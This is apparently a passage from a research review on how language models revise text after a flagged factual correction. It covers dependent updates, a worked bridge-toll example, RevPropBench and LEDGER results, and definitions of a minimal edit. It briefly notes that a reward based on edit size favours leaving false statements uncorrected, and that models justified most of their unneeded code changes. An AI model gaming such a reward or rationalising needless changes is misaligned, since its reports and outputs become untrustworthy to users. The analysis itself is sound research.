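| Llama 3.3 70B, returning the full text | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, returning the full text | 90.4% |

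The first row shows how much a strict ban on changing unflagged text lowers performance. The second shows that a plain search recovers most of that loss, at least in papers that repeat their numbers this often. The models used different output formats, so differences between them in the table could come from the format, the model, or both.

Kruthof defines a *collateral damage rate*, the share of protected sentences that a revision damages, but doesn't report it for the models. It is therefore unclear whether Opus 4.7 found more dependents because it understood the text better or because it rewrote more of it.

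The labels are also open to question. The generator applies a fixed rule to decide matters of convention, such as whether 80 documents make a "small-scale" dataset. In a pilot, Kruthof and an outside annotator rated a sample of 64 sentences. On the paraphrases, they agreed closely about whether a revision expressed the new fact (a kappa of 0.93), but their agreement about whether the sentence should have changed was no better than chance. Kappa can be near zero even when two people give the same answer almost every time, so they may not have disagreed often, but the pilot doesn't confirm that readers would demand all of these updates.

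### Linked records

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) introduced RevPropBench, a benchmark of structured records such as itineraries, invoices and project schedules. In each case, a user builds up a record in conversation with a model and then asks for one change. One user plans a trip that begins on 14 May and sets other dates relative to the start, such as a museum visit six days after it and a flight home eight days after it. When the user moves the start to 17 May, eight other dates also have to move by three days. The record stores only the resulting dates, and their link to the start appears only in the conversation, so nothing in the record would look wrong if the museum visit stayed on 20 May.

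Other corrections require changes elsewhere only under certain conditions. For example, raising the daily volume of data in a pipeline changes how the system divides up its storage only if the new volume crosses a threshold. The model has to check the passages that might be affected, but may then have to leave them alone.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the set of correct changes for each of the 150 cases. One person then spent more than 32 hours over ten days reviewing the drafts, and asked Claude to explain unclear choices. The reviewer corrected 22 sets of changes and reworded one request. The annotations distinguish changes the user asked for from changes that follow from those, and mark a change as optional if leaving the old value would be equally acceptable. Some of Claude's omissions may remain, because there was only one reviewer, who started from Claude's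 drafts.

Six models, mostly small, output only their changes to a record. A case counted as complete only if the final record matched the annotated one exactly. Given both the record and the conversation, the models completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the 120 test cases, and GPT-5.4 mini did best. Adding the conversation to the record raised Qwen3.5-122B's completion rate from 81.7% to 90.3%. Most errors were missed updates rather than needless changes, which the output format probably helped to limit.

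Kikuta then tested whether extra computation would help. Each method in the table used five calls to the model:

| Method | Change in completion rate (%), lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Make four attempts, then have the model choose one | +3.3 to +12.5 |
| Make five attempts and keep the most typical one | +1.8 to +7.7 |
| Make one attempt and have the model review it four times | +0.5 to +8.2 |
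| Merge five attempts, keeping changes that any of them made, or that most made | −0.8 to +4.8 |
| Merge five attempts, keeping only changes that all of them made | −21.3 to −13.2 |

The last row shows a risk of voting on edits, a method Goto and colleagues used to remove needless polishing from grammar corrections. When dependents are hard to find, some attempts will miss them, and requiring a unanimous vote then discards the correct updates. Choosing one whole attempt avoids this. Keeping the most typical of three attempts took 12% to 36% longer than a single attempt, because the attempts ran in parallel. Letting the model choose among three took two to six times as long.

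### Three editors and five sentences

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced a similar task for fiction. The second sentence of a five-sentence story changes, and a model has to make the ending fit with as few changes as possible. *DTO* (2026) uses the same task. In one of its stories, the new second sentence makes the day rainy, so an ending about sneezing and allergies becomes one about getting wet and cold.

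The Carrow paragraph can be extended to five sentences in the same way:

> (1) The road bridge at Carrow opened in 1934. (2) It replaced a ferry that stopped running whenever the river froze. (3) From the first day, the town charged a toll of one penny a crossing. (4) The council abolished the toll in 1944, ten years after the opening. (5) By then, carters had paid it for exactly a decade.

The verifier again reports that the bridge opened in 1932. The dependency graph is short:

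$$\text{opened 1934},\ \text{abolished 1944}\ \longrightarrow\ \text{toll lasted ten years}\ \longrightarrow\ \text{“ten” in (4), “a decade” in (5)}$$

Sentence 1 is the direct target, sentences 4 and 5 require updates, and sentences 2 and 3 are protected.

The first editor changes 1934 to 1932 and stops. The second follows the arrows, so it also changes "ten" to "twelve" and "a decade" to "twelve years". The third rewrites everything:

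> The Carrow road bridge opened in 1932. It replaced a ferry that often shut down in winter. The town charged a penny toll on every crossing from the start. In 1944, twelve years after the opening, the council scrapped the toll. Carters had been paying for twelve years by then.

| Editor | Flagged fact corrected | Dependents updated | Protected sentences damaged | Words edited, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
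| Changes only the flagged sentence | yes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Follows the dependencies | yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| Rewrites everything | yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | about 34 |

The rewrite damages sentence 2 by changing when the ferry stopped. It also rewords sentence 3, but that doesn't count as damage here because the meaning stays the same.

A verifier that checks only the opening year would pass all three versions. A measure of distance from the draft would rank the one-word edit first, although it leaves two false statements in the text. If a researcher recorded that edit as the smallest known fix, the second editor would have an excess edit distance of 3/55, or about 0.05, because it also corrected those statements. A training reward based on edit size would then favour the editor that left them uncorrected.

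### What the smallest edit has to include

It isn't quite enough to define the minimal edit as the smallest change that corrects the flagged fact and leaves the whole text consistent, because that change can introduce a new error. In the Carrow example, an editor could change 1934 to 1932 and 1944 to 1942. The toll would again have lasted ten years, and the text would be consistent after an edit of two words instead of four. But the council abolished the toll in 1944, so the new end date would be wrong.

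The arrows in the graph rule this out. The length of the toll follows from the two dates, while the year of abolition doesn't follow from the year of opening. A better definition is therefore

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in S} d(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the draft, $d$ is edit distance and $S$ is the set of texts that state the corrected fact, update whatever depends on it and keep every fact that doesn't. There may be several equally good answers, as the optional changes in RevPropBench show. The itinerary also explains why the definition mentions dependence as well as consistency, since the museum visit can be out of date without contradicting anything.

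With this definition, a fixed cap on edit size is unsafe. A limit of three words would block the correct Carrow edit but allow both the incomplete one and the one that makes 1944 wrong. The cap would have to grow with the number of dependents, which the system can't determine without first looking for them. A rule that reverts every unflagged change is also unsafe unless it exempts dependents.

No system can search every possible revision for the smallest, so in practice it needs a weaker test. Goel and colleagues call a patch *1-minimal* if undoing any single change makes it fail the check. The four-word Carrow edit is 1-minimal if the verifier checks the lengths of time as well as the year. If the verifier checks only the year, the system can undo "twelve" in both places and still pass the check, which leaves the one-word edit.

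Comparing sentences in pairs can also miss an inconsistency. A text might say that the bridge opened in 1932, that the toll ended in 1944, and that the toll lasted ten years from the opening. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is compatible. For the same reason, checking each part of a long document separately isn't enough.

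### Finding the dependents

One approach is to list the parts of a text that depend on the flagged passage before editing it. This is easier in code, because software can trace which parts of a program use which others. In *CodePlan* (2023), a system updates a dependency graph after each edit and uses it to list the blocks of code that the edit may affect. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests part of this process separately, with 58 cases in which a search tool is given a known edit and has to find the other files it affects.

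For prose, *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses a language model to build a graph of dependencies between passages. The model finds explicit references, such as "Figure 3", and judges whether one passage would become incomplete or ambiguous without another. For each edit, the system retrieves the passage to be edited, the passages it relies on and the passages that rely on it. After the edit, the system checks that the things referred to still exist and that terms are still consistent.

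Across six models and 1,900 test cases, average consistency rose from 56.6% to 76.5% with the graph. GPT-5.2 scored 80.1% at low reasoning effort with the graph and 57.6% at high effort without it, so a list of dependents can help more than longer reasoning. But the baseline could edit only the targeted section, even though it could read the whole document, so part of the gain may come from allowing edits elsewhere.

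A fairer comparison is with the same system without dependency tracking, which scored 62.5%. With only the final check removed, it scored 71.1%. The consistency score came from programs that tested references, terms and numbering, which overlap with what the final check covers. These programs wouldn't detect that "a few hundred items" had become false. The system also reached only 54% on reorganising documents.

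A verifier can check the text for conflicts after a correction. He et al. ask a model whether a group of claims can all be true, then narrow the group to the smallest set that can't. Their system deletes just enough claims to break every conflict it finds. On sets of 24 to 32 claims with planted contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the sound claims when repairing the whole set at once and 95.7% with this procedure. The advantage did not hold on a second dataset, where Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98.4% without the procedure and 95.8% with it.

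This would be useful for finding that "ten" no longer fits, but the repair step is wrong for a correction because it could also restore consistency by deleting the claim about 1932. The system would have to treat the corrected fact as fixed and rewrite the claims that depend on it instead of deleting them.

Another approach is to let the editor make extra changes but require a reason for each. In the closest test, which used code, Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their finished patches and drop any they couldn't. About 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, and dropping them broke only 1.8% of working patches. But the models found just 35.5% of the unneeded code, so they evidently produced a justification for most of it.

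Automatically undoing changes, and keeping each reversal if the available tests still passed, removed 67.3% of the unneeded code but left 10.9% of the patches broken. Most of the code it wrongly removed did something that no available test covered, just as a check on the opening year wouldn't cover how long the toll lasted. Asking for reasons is therefore a safer way to protect dependent changes, although undoing changes is better at removing needless ones.

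Kruthof's planning experiment is another reason for caution, because asking an editor to declare its changes beforehand made it miss more dependents. Kruthof suggests checking the plan against a separate detector before the edit, and says the next step is to test systems that check a revision and then revise again. Kruthof didn't test either idea, but Kikuta tested a simple form of the second by having models review their own changes. This helped every model, though usually less than choosing among several attempts. A reason that refers to the corrected fact would at least be easy to check in some cases. For example, if the editor writes that "ten" became "twelve" because the toll ran from 1932 to 1944, a program can check the subtraction.
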